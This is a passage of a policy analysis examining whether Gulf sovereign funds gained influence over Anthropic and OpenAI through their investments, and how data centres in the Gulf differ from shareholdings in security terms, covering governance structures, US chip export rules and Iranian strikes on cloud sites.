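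That difference of 0.8% would have been worth roughly $10 billion at the listing price, allowing for shares issued since. Employees paid in shares would have noticed the loss, and a lower share price might also have made hiring a little harder. But the wish to keep a slightly larger share of the company is a much weaker moral defence of taking Gulf money than the need to stay at the frontier.

Anthropic could have paid for the same computing in 2025 without QIA, because it finished the year with many billions of dollars unspent. QIA invested up to an estimated $1.5 billion that year, equal to about 30% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second half. A cut of that size in its training runs would have mattered, and raising less money overall would have slowed its growth.

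The remaining possibility is that a smaller reserve would have made suppliers less willing to sign long contracts. Subtracting the highest estimate of Gulf money leaves Anthropic with about $117 billion in June 2026 instead of $131.7 billion. It is hard to imagine a supplier trusting the larger balance but not the smaller one. The effect could have been greater at the end of 2025, when Anthropic had much less in the bank and began making its largest commitments, though QIA was then the only recent Gulf investor.

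Money may not have been the main limit on Anthropic's growth by 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch report that the company listed its inability to secure enough computing power among its major risks. With unmet demand and more than $100 billion in the bank, it was probably waiting for chips, buildings and electricity. More cash could reserve future capacity, but it couldn't get a new data centre built that year.

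Anthropic could also borrow. By October 2026 it had a $15 billion credit line from banks and could draw another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Lenders would hardly have offered such terms in July 2025, when Anthropic was losing nearly two dollars for every dollar of revenue. The credit line and notes together were many times larger than the total the Gulf funds had plausibly invested.

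### OpenAI's larger appetite and thinner evidence

OpenAI's need is harder to judge because outsiders have no prospectus showing its cash, losses and commitments. The company has not yet listed, and Hindustan Times reports that it has postponed its offering to 2027. Apart from the $122 billion round that OpenAI announced itself, most figures for its 2026 fundraising come from journalists' unnamed sources.

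OpenAI's plans are enormous, but Stargate's $500 billion target isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion. Stargate's partners will pay part of the target, and Anthropic's figure covers a longer period and includes contracts that Anthropic may cancel. OpenAI seems to depend more on investors for now. Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 while OpenAI's losses deepened, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

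The March round shows that OpenAI could raise very large sums almost entirely outside the Gulf. If MGX bought an equal one-fifth share of the final portion, it supplied less than 2% of the round.

Gulf money is more likely to have made a difference in OpenAI's autumn round than in any other round either company has raised. Each investor matters more when a company can't fill a round at the price it wants, and by early November OpenAI had closed only $11 billion of the $30 billion or more it wanted, at a lower valuation than it had sought. Fortune had reported in June that OpenAI's existing shares were in less demand than Anthropic's.

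Lowering the valuation further would have diluted OpenAI's owners only slightly. At the first closing's valuation of $1.25 trillion, $11 billion bought just under 0.9% of the company. At a valuation 10% lower, it would have bought about 1%. The danger for OpenAI was that too few investors would buy at any price it was willing to accept, which might have forced it to delay some spending. If Emirati investors supplied half of the first closing, OpenAI would have been $5.5 billion short without them.

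That would hardly have threatened OpenAI's survival seven months after a $122 billion round, unless the company had already spent or promised most of that money, but it could have slowed some projects. The Emirati funds may also have mattered beyond their own contribution, because OpenAI had wanted them to anchor the round by committing early, which reassures hesitant investors. If SoftBank or the American firms joined only because Abu Dhabi had, the Emirati funds were responsible for more of the $11 billion than they contributed themselves.

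The case that the labs needed Gulf capital is therefore stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, but only for the autumn of 2026. It doesn't apply to MGX's earlier purchases, because OpenAI had many other willing investors then. OpenAI's need for electricity and sites is separate, since it would still need places to put its chips even if American funds filled the entire round.

### Evidence that could settle the question

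Anthropic's internal cash forecasts from July 2025 would be the most useful documents for judging the memo. They would show when managers expected the money to run out, how large a round they thought they could raise without the Gulf, and which training runs or chip orders depended on Gulf money. If the forecasts included a plan for staying at the frontier without Gulf investors, the memo's phrase "substantially harder" was an exaggeration even in July 2025.

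For each later round, the decisive evidence is the list of how much each investor offered and how much the company accepted. If Anthropic cut back offers from American pension funds to make room for MGX in February 2026, it chose Gulf money when it had alternatives. If those funds had already invested all they wanted and the round was still several billion dollars short, MGX's money made the round larger. A draft agreement that set a lower share price if MGX did not invest would suggest that capital would have been more expensive without MGX. A supplier contract that depended on the round reaching a certain size would suggest that Anthropic would have grown more slowly.

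For OpenAI, the order of events in the autumn matters as much as the amounts. Evidence that other investors signed before Abu Dhabi would weaken the idea that they needed an Emirati anchor investor. The prospectus OpenAI publishes before it lists should at least show how much cash it had when it sought the money.

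## Whether a minority investor gains influence

A lab can refuse an investor's requests if it can easily replace that investor. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argue that an organisation tends to accommodate whoever controls something it needs, a theory known as resource dependence. The pressure grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to withhold it, and the difficulty of finding it elsewhere. Votes are only one source of such power, so a supplier with no shares can have a strong hold on a company. A shareholder may have very little influence once the company has its money.

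In the July 2025 memo, Amodei relied on the idea of a passive stake, meaning shares that bring a financial return but no board seat and little or no vote. Such a stake limits an investor's formal rights, but the investor may still have influence if the company hopes it will invest again or has other dealings with it.

### Votes and board seats at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Two carry a claim on the company's value, and the other three exist only to allocate control.

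| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
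| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain matters | No |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

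Amazon's 1.92 billion shares make up about 14.7% of Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. An investor with 1% of the outstanding shares, which is near the low end of what MGX probably owns, would therefore have about 131 million shares, worth $12.7 billion at the first day's closing price.

If those shares are all Class A, they carry about 0.9% of the general vote. This follows from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, where Dario Amodei's personal holding of roughly 240 million shares carries 1.6%. The seven founders together control 50.1%, and their personal holdings add about 11%.

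The 1% holder can vote on shareholder proposals and on the three of seven directors whom the Trust does not choose. It can also sue to make the directors weigh the public purpose against profit, a right Delaware law gives anyone with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation. But it cannot elect a director alone, dismiss Amodei, or order Anthropic to build a data centre. If the founders voted together, they would outvote all the outside shareholders combined.

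A split among the founders could give outside shareholders a say. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the votes that Class A holders cast, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* (2026). The 1% holder's weight would then roughly double, to about 1.7%. That might matter in a close vote, but the investor can't cause the split by itself.

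The Trust controls the board separately, through a single share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Ewan Kingston, a business-ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority. But he answers "kinda" to the question of whether the Trust elects that majority as promised, and thezvi writes that one of the seats has more complicated rules.

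Thezvi also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This seriously weakens the Trust as a check on the founders, but much less as a check on Abu Dhabi, because an outside investor would still have to persuade the founders.

If fewer than three founders remain at their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share disappears. Class A holders would then decide general votes and elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't appoint. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms. An investor who wanted to change the board would have to win elections over several years, and the Trust would keep its majority as long as its own share remained.

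A board seat gives an investor a vote and lets it see plans before they are final and argue against them. The venture firm Spark Capital is the only investor known to have a director at Anthropic, according to The Business Times. Spark invested $75 million in 2023, far less than later investors who got no seat. An early investor could evidently get terms that later investors did not get with larger sums. No Gulf fund is known to have a seat.

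### The board at OpenAI

OpenAI's investors have even less formal say over who runs the company. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company and can remove any of them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% and the Foundation about 26%, but neither Microsoft nor an investor with 1% could elect a director.

OpenAI's public account of its structure doesn't specify what else investors can vote on. Nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company when the restructuring took effect, so the Foundation's oversight is not very independent. As at Anthropic, this arrangement restrains outside investors more than it restrains management. MGX has no known seat on either OpenAI board.

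OpenAI's history shows that a company's formal structure can do little to determine who has influence over it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat and no vote on the dismissal. It offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. A planned sale of employees' shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, also gave many of them a financial reason to want him back. Within five days Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him, including Toner, had left the board.

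The employees probably mattered more than Microsoft did, but Microsoft could credibly offer to hire them because it had the money and computing power to put them to work. Its influence came from these resources rather than voting rights, as resource dependence theory predicts. A Gulf fund that owns a percent or two of a lab has no comparable way to take on its workforce.

### Access to information

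A state might value early knowledge of what a new model can do, especially in cyberwarfare. Large investors in private companies usually receive regular financial reports that the public doesn't see. They may also learn about products and plans while deciding whether to invest again. Shares don't entitle them to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy.

US law limits this channel. The federal Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review even a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the stake comes with a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or involvement in decisions about the technology. A fund that wants to avoid a review has a reason to stay passive. The rules do less to prevent influence through casual conversations between executives and important shareholders.

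OpenAI has recognised that investors can carry information to its rivals. In Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman said under oath that investors with continuing access to confidential information had been told they would lose it if they made non-passive investments in OpenAI's competitors. This rule is relevant to MGX, which owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but MGX's information rights at OpenAI are not public.

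Anthropic's listing has narrowed the gap between what large and small shareholders know about the company. Private investors' contractual rights to information usually end when a company lists, and US securities rules generally bar a listed company from giving important information to selected shareholders without telling the public. MGX should therefore know little more than any careful reader of Anthropic's filings, unless it has a commercial agreement with Anthropic that neither side has disclosed.

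### The hope of more money

Amodei worried most about this channel, which he called "soft power" in the memo. Executives who expect to ask an investor for money again next year may drop a critical sentence from a policy paper, or decide that another abuse is a better example. Neither side would record a concession, and the executives might believe they had made none.

The theory helps identify when this is likely. In July 2025 Anthropic needed a large round and could not be sure of filling it. By November 2026 the position had nearly reversed. Demand for the listing was close to seven times the shares available, and bankers told would-be buyers that Anthropic would favour existing backers, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported. MGX wanted more shares and Anthropic could choose who got them, so MGX had a reason to stay on good terms.

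When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had also exercised in full their option to buy another 147 million shares at $83 each. This raised $12.2 billion before fees, not much less than the highest estimate of Gulf funds' total investment in Anthropic by June. A company that can raise that much through one clause of its listing agreement has little to fear from displeasing one fund.

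OpenAI was in a weaker position that autumn because it was struggling to fill its round. If the funds' soft power influenced either company in November 2026, it more likely influenced OpenAI. This is an inference from OpenAI's bargaining position, and no report has identified anything the company did or left unsaid to please the funds.

### Contracts and the investor's government

An investor without votes can still have influence if the company depends on it commercially. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for about 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, International Business Times Australia reports. The three also rent it computing power. If one of them made Claude harder to buy, Anthropic would soon lose revenue.

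*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Few such conditions on Anthropic's funding have been documented. This one gives the company a reason to sell more, sooner, which could conflict with a wish to hold back a risky model. No one has reported a similar condition on Gulf money at Anthropic.

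The best protection against investor influence is to keep investors and suppliers separate, or at least to have several of each. Anthropic has kept them separate in the Gulf, as far as anyone can tell. Abu Dhabi's state bodies, however, are OpenAI's shareholders, its customers and its hosts at Stargate UAE, so a quarrel over one relationship could spread to the others. OpenAI has some power over them too, since a government that has built its permit system around OpenAI's models can't replace them quickly. Outsiders would need to know the value of the contracts and the terms for ending them to tell which side depends more on the other.

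Governments can also help or hurt a company in ways that an ordinary fund can't. Because Sheikh Tahnoon is its chairman, MGX could help a lab that needs an export licence or is in trouble with Washington.

Abu Dhabi's need for American chips limits what it can do with this channel. If it were caught using a shareholding to pressure an American lab, members of Congress could cite this to oppose its next export licence. No public evidence shows that Abu Dhabi has interceded for Anthropic in Washington.

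### What research on sovereign funds has found

Economists have looked for influence by comparing companies before and after a sovereign fund buys in. *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (Kathryn Dewenter, Xi Han and Paul Malatesta, 2010) studied more than 200 purchases of shares in listed companies. In slightly more than half of the companies, it found at least one later event that suggested the fund was monitoring or influencing the business. These events might have happened without the fund, so they are a sign of activity more than proof of control.

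Jason Kotter and Ugur Lel reached a milder conclusion in *Friends or Foes?* (2011), a study of about 400 investments. Share prices rose when the investments became public, but the companies' performance and governance did not change much in the long run. On those measures, sovereign funds looked like other passive institutions.

The largest of the three studies, *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015) by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, found more reason for concern. It compared about 1,000 sovereign investments with nearly 6,000 by private investors. Share prices rose less after a sovereign fund bought in than after a comparable private purchase. Return on assets and sales growth declined over the next three years at the companies sovereign funds had bought into. The price discount was larger when the fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government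 control bought a bigger stake. The researchers took this as evidence that political influence lowers a company's value.

MGX fits both parts of that last finding, because it is close to the rulers of Abu Dhabi but has only a small stake in Anthropic and no known board seat. The studies suggest that its investment would have little effect on Anthropic's business performance. They are much less useful for predicting whether Anthropic's policy staff would soften a paper on Emirati surveillance, because that would hardly show up in sales or return on assets. They also covered listed companies, while the Gulf funds bought most of their shares in the labs before any listing.

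### What Anthropic has done since the money arrived

Chip exports are a good place to look for a change because the Gulf states care so much about them. In April 2025, before the memo, Anthropic supported the Biden administration's rule on chip exports. It asked Washington to lower the amount of computing power that the rule's middle group of countries, including the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, could buy without a licence. It also suggested that countries with secure data centres could get more chips through agreements between governments.

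After QIA invested, Anthropic remained just as firm about China. In January 2026 Amodei likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The remark was awkward for Nvidia, an Anthropic supplier and investor that wanted to sell chips there. Nvidia nevertheless agreed to buy $10 billion of shares in the November private placement. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic can contradict a much more important backer than MGX without losing that backer's money.

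Anthropic's hostility to Chinese chip purchases does Abu Dhabi almost no harm, now that G42 has given up its Huawei equipment. The better test of influence is whether Anthropic still objects to chips going to the Gulf. The company is not known to have objected publicly to the licences that G42 received in November 2025, two months after QIA's investment. It may have had other reasons for staying silent, since the Biden rule was gone by then and a company that can contest only a few policies might sensibly have chosen to focus on China. Still, chip exports to the Gulf are the one subject on which the public record leaves room for the accommodation that Amodei feared.

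In the same week that it announced QIA's investment, Anthropic also tightened its customer rules to exclude companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places such as China, on the ground that their governments could compel them to share data. Anthropic evidently accepted that a state can exert influence across borders through ownership. But the rule covers only majority stakes, and every Gulf fund owns far less than half of Anthropic.

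Anthropic's known data-centre agreements don't include a site in the Gulf. According to The Business Times, it formed a partnership in August 2026 to build data centres with the Australian firm Macquarie Asset Management and Singapore's GIC, which had first invested in Anthropic in 2025. The deal shows that a sovereign fund can go from owning about 1% of Anthropic to helping build its infrastructure within about a year. Amodei had told staff to refuse that kind of expansion from Gulf investors. There is nothing improper in the GIC deal, and the fund may simply have offered good terms.

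Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024, the only known case in which it has kept out a particular Gulf state. Its public accusation against the UAE in September 2026 is stronger evidence of independence. No outlet has reported a concession to MGX or QIA, but a private promise, or a criticism that staff decided not to publish, would not appear in the public record.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

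Anthropic faced much more open pressure in early 2026. Since July 2025, it had held a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

When Anthropic would not drop them, Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using its products. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened both the contract and Anthropic's business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling did not by itself end the dispute, because Anthropic had brought a separate challenge in a federal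 appeals court in Washington.

The episode shows that Anthropic will give up revenue and accept a powerful enemy to keep a position it has stated publicly. The risk remained after the court victory. In its prospectus, the company warned that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

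Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand does not show that it would resist an investor as firmly. The Pentagon made an explicit demand about how it could use the product, and everyone could see whether Anthropic gave in. Giving in would have embarrassed the company in front of its staff and customers, many of whom admired the refusal. An investor such as MGX can benefit from decisions that nobody notices, and Anthropic has published no list of things it will never do for a shareholder, so it has no stated limit to defend in public.

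Losing investors can also harm a young company more than losing a customer. Other customers may replace the lost purchases, but a company whose investors refuse to put in more money may be unable to train its next model. Anthropic had just announced its $30 billion round, which MGX co-led, when the dispute came to a head, so it could afford to lose a government contract. Gulf investment may therefore have made Anthropic slightly less dependent on Washington, even if it also made the company slightly more dependent on Abu Dhabi.

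Reuters reported in March 2026 that some investors were urging Anthropic to calm the dispute. They had no vote that could compel it, and Anthropic went to court anyway. But they could get their views heard by its leadership during a crisis, a modest influence that ordinary shareholders don't have.

### Whether the listing weakened private backers

A listing gives a company another way to raise money, so it should weaken every earlier investor's influence. Anthropic can now sell shares to thousands of buyers who can't easily act together. It also loses no cash when a shareholder leaves, because someone else buys the shares. A large sale might lower the share price, but holders of more than 0.5% must wait up to a year before selling all their shares, The Tech Portal reports. MGX is almost certainly in that group, so it can't credibly threaten a quick exit.

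Listing has not made the Gulf stakes in Anthropic easy to see. Asianet Newsable reports that the prospectus names investors with less than 5% individually only if they are selling in the offering. Anthropic could disclose their stakes voluntarily.

The main pressure on Anthropic may now come from the share price. Employees hold much of their wealth in shares, and a falling price would make it harder to recruit, borrow and pay for acquisitions. The founders' votes protect them from being removed over a bad quarter but not from these effects. Anthropic told investors that its governance could lead to decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Despite that warning, investors may sell when Anthropic makes such a decision.

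On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure new systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Thezvi, however, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its research. If he is right, competition limits Anthropic's freedom far more than MGX does.

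Until OpenAI goes public, it has to negotiate each large sale of shares with a fairly small number of investors, some of whom also control things it needs in Abu Dhabi. Its Foundation can prevent these investors from choosing a director, but it can't supply the money if they decline to invest.

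## Whether computing sites in the Gulf differ from shares

Amodei was willing to take Gulf money but not to build data centres in the Gulf, where a government could take them over. The distinction is useful only if a host government has powers that a shareholder lacks, and if Gulf investors don't gain the same powers through their investments.

### What a host government can do to a data centre

The Emirati government's most direct option is to seize the chips. If police entered a site, an operator in the United States could lock the software remotely but couldn't move the machines. The government would have to run them without Nvidia's repairs and updates, and it would probably never receive another American chip. Seizure would make sense only in a crisis, if the government already expected to lose its American supply or thought it had enough chips.

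Cutting a site's power would take less force than seizing it. State companies run Abu Dhabi's electricity system, so the government could slow or stop a site and blame a technical fault. Doing so would not give the government any computing power, but the possibility could give it leverage in a contract dispute.

A government could also press the operator, which needs permits for its buildings and visas for its foreign staff. An official could ask what a particular person had typed into ChatGPT, or ask that the model avoid certain subjects. Quiet pressure is more likely than seizure because the government risks little by it and the operator also has reasons not to publicise it.

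Finally, the government could try to get a model's weights. With a copy, it could run the model without the developer's rules or monitoring. Any site that runs the model for users must have the weights on its machines. Companies encrypt the files and restrict who has the keys, but a machine is harder to protect from someone with physical access to it. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, pointed out in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the law should require AI companies to protect their weights with strong security.

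Stolen weights are of little use without hardware to run them. A large data centre in the Gulf would put both the weights and the chips within reach of the same government.

The table compares a host government's options with those of two kinds of Gulf investor.

| Action | Government of the country where the site is | Gulf owner of a site in the United States | Shareholder with 1–2% of the lab |
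|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the chips | Can use its police or change its laws | Could lock a tenant out, but a US court could order it to stop | Cannot |
| Cut the power | Can, through the electricity grid | Could, in breach of contract | Cannot |
| Press the operator | Can use permits, visas and criminal law | Can use the terms of the lease | Can only persuade, or withhold future money |
| Seek the weights | Can try to reach the machines that hold them | Could try, but would risk prosecution in the US | Gets no access through its shares |

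Amodei is right that a small shareholding gives a government much less power, on all four counts, than a data centre on its soil. Abu Dhabi would have both kinds of power over OpenAI.

The damage a host country could do to a lab depends on how much of the lab's computing is there. Stargate UAE should cost about $30 billion, or 6% of what the Stargate venture plans to spend on American sites. OpenAI could probably lose a site of that size and keep operating. The threat would be more serious if the site grew, or if OpenAI's American sites fell behind schedule.

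### Training a model and serving it

Training, which produces a model's weights, can occupy tens of thousands of closely connected chips for months. Developers save their progress along the way, so a power cut would mainly delay the work rather than destroy it. The greater danger is that a host with access to the machines could copy or tamper with an unreleased model.

Serving means running the finished model for users. Each request needs only a few chips, so a company can spread the work over many sites and redirect users if one fails. A serving site holds the weights of finished models and handles whatever users type or upload.

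OpenAI already serves models from data centres in the UAE. It didn't rule out training models at Stargate UAE when it announced the site, and the Nvidia chips planned for it can both train and serve models.

Serving AI models also carries risk, because a state gets military or police value from AI by running it. A government that wanted thousands of agents to write propaganda or search intercepted messages would need a trained model's weights and enough chips to run it, but wouldn't need to train anything itself.

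This leaves a gap in Anthropic's promise. In 2026 the company began processing Claude requests on Amazon's servers in India, because banks and government bodies there wanted their data to stay in the country, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock*. Gulf customers could ask for the same. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it had built no data centre in the region while Amazon ran Claude in the UAE. Anthropic isn't known to offer such a service in the Gulf. Its promise would be much clearer if it covered where the model's weights may go rather than what the company builds.

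### American rules on chips for the UAE

For several years Washington kept large numbers of advanced chips out of the Gulf because it feared they would reach China. The licence requirement behind that policy dates from November 2023 (Wise, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*).

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a broader rule that sorted countries into three groups. It would have let close allies buy AI chips freely, limited sales to a large middle group that included the UAE, and blocked almost all sales to China and other adversaries. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but the 2023 licence requirement remained.

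That same month the United States and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI. The UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure in return for access to chips. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced that the UAE had reaffirmed this promise, but gave no sum for it.

The first large approvals came in November 2025. Commerce authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The department said the companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

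In a later project, HUMAIN plans to deploy about 27,000 Nvidia chips and develop up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or roughly 3 kilowatts per chip. By that rough measure, the 35,000 chips in G42's November licence would need about 109 megawatts and would fill only a little over half of Stargate UAE's first 200-megawatt phase.

Washington removed that constraint in July 2026. Under the rule published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these buyers can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

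- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- G42 and its computing company Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The rule does not limit the number of chips. The recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, and separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. For other goods, such as military equipment, the rule mostly widens access to exceptions that carry their own conditions. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) therefore cautions that press reports of licence-free trade overstated the change.

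Anthropic is not on the list, which is consistent with its promise. But Amazon and Google, which already supply Anthropic with computing power, are both on the list, so American export rules would do little to stop Anthropic from serving Claude in the UAE through either company.

The main security measure the rule describes is a BIS officer stationed in the UAE, who works with local authorities to stop smugglers from diverting American technology. The officer may help keep chips from reaching China, but can't prevent the Emirati government from misusing chips that stay in the country, which is the danger Amodei described. The US government has also approved the UAE's armed forces as a buyer.

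Qatar's approval was much larger than the first Emirati one. On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies own in Qatar, and the rest are for the state-owned company QAI. At HUMAIN's ratio of power to chips, all 300,000 would need more than 900 megawatts, nearly the full capacity of Stargate UAE.

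In November 2026, some members of Congress who want tighter controls renewed a push to attach several chip bills to the annual defence act, after a leadership crisis at Nvidia drew attention to the company's foreign dealings. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to how customers use the chips.

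### G42's ties to China

G42's past ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies made American officials wary of it. If G42 had kept those partners while filling its data centres with Nvidia chips, the Chinese companies might have been able to rent the chips remotely, without smuggling any.

G42 responded by choosing the United States. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company couldn't work with both sides. American inspectors can check that the Huawei equipment is gone, but they will find it harder to establish whether former partners still have access to know-how or to people inside the company.

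June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that other Emirati investors, including Mubadala, still put money into China. She noted that Washington hasn't given Emirati companies blanket approval. Withholding it makes sense if G42's promises bind only G42, but it also means officials have to keep watching for money and staff moving between state bodies that Sheikh Tahnoon and his relatives oversee.

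Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American owners, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated by Hindustan Times. The July rule gives G42 and Core42 until April 2027 to become American companies, after which they would have to apply for approval. The rule doesn't define an American company, and Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its current status without restructuring.

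If G42 restructured, American shareholders might gain a say in how it ran its data centres, and American courts would have more power over it. But the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the government could seize them from an American owner as easily as from an Emirati one. Washington treats ownership as a safeguard, whereas Amodei argues that location matters more.

### The cryptocurrency allegations

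Export licences protect American interests only if officials decide on them honestly. Critics doubt that they do, citing two deals with World Liberty Financial, the cryptocurrency company of the Trump and Witkoff families. The first was the sale of a 49% stake to Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives.

The second involved MGX directly. World Liberty, the Trump family's company, announced in May 2025 that MGX would use World Liberty's digital token, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Each token is meant to be worth one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for each token, invests it in safe assets such as government debt, and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion in tokens would earn about $80 million a year while they stayed in circulation. MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars, which would have earned World Liberty nothing.

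The announcement came about two weeks before Trump and the Emirati president presented the Abu Dhabi campus. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley called for an ethics investigation, and Democratic lawmakers have since asked whether Sheikh Tahnoon's purchase influenced the chip approvals. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The Emirati ambassador in Washington attributed the July 2026 rule to decades of cooperation between the two countries.

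The July decision also has a strong explanation unrelated to cryptocurrency. Hindustan Times reports that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran in 2026 and intercepted hundreds of missiles, and that an American official said this had shown it to be a reliable ally. The war can't explain the May 2025 agreement, which came before it, but the UAE had also been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration and had promised $1.4 trillion of investment. No public evidence shows that anyone traded a licence for a payment. Still, the president's family had a financial interest in good relations with the man who controls G42, so a lab has good reason not to treat Washington's approval as proof that a site is safe.

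### Whether the sites tie the Gulf to the United States

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, argues for building in the Gulf. He told EnterpriseAM that the region is making itself part of America's "global compute footprint", and that American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other enough to create a "lock-in effect". The chips come from Nvidia and much of the software from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. Rival chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. On this view, a Gulf government that mistreated an American operator would put its whole AI industry at risk.

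Soliman also expects the Gulf to grow more independent. He describes sovereignty as "a spectrum of growing autonomy that no single external power can fully gatekeep", helped by abundant energy and by AI models that anyone can download. Greater autonomy would make Gulf states less dependent on American operators, and that dependence is part of what protects the operators. A government that can run a good open model on chips it already has could cope with a break with OpenAI much better than one that relies on ChatGPT.

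Toner and Langlois object to concentrating so much computing power under governments of this kind. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends instead that a coalition of democracies pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains to build AI infrastructure. It concedes that no democracy, not even the United States, can build all of it alone.

In the paper's cost model, chips and other computing equipment make up most of the capital cost of a data centre. They cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference to the total. The Gulf's main advantages are probably quick access to electricity and governments willing to pay for the equipment. These matter a great deal to a company that can't get enough power at home, but much less if it can get power in Canada or Norway a year later.

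The argument partly depends on how urgently computing is needed. If a year's delay would let China catch up, building in Abu Dhabi might be worth the risk. If American companies mainly want to serve more customers sooner, they would be accepting a lasting security risk for a temporary commercial gain. The lock-in argument is strongest while the Gulf needs a steady supply of new chips, and the US government reduced its leverage when it approved purchases without a limit.

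### The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres

The war with Iran showed that computing sites in the Gulf are at risk whatever the host government intends. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports damage to the buildings and their power supply, and further damage from water used to put out fires.

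Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones so that two can keep working if one fails, but the strikes disabled two at once. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem and several large Emirati banks reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

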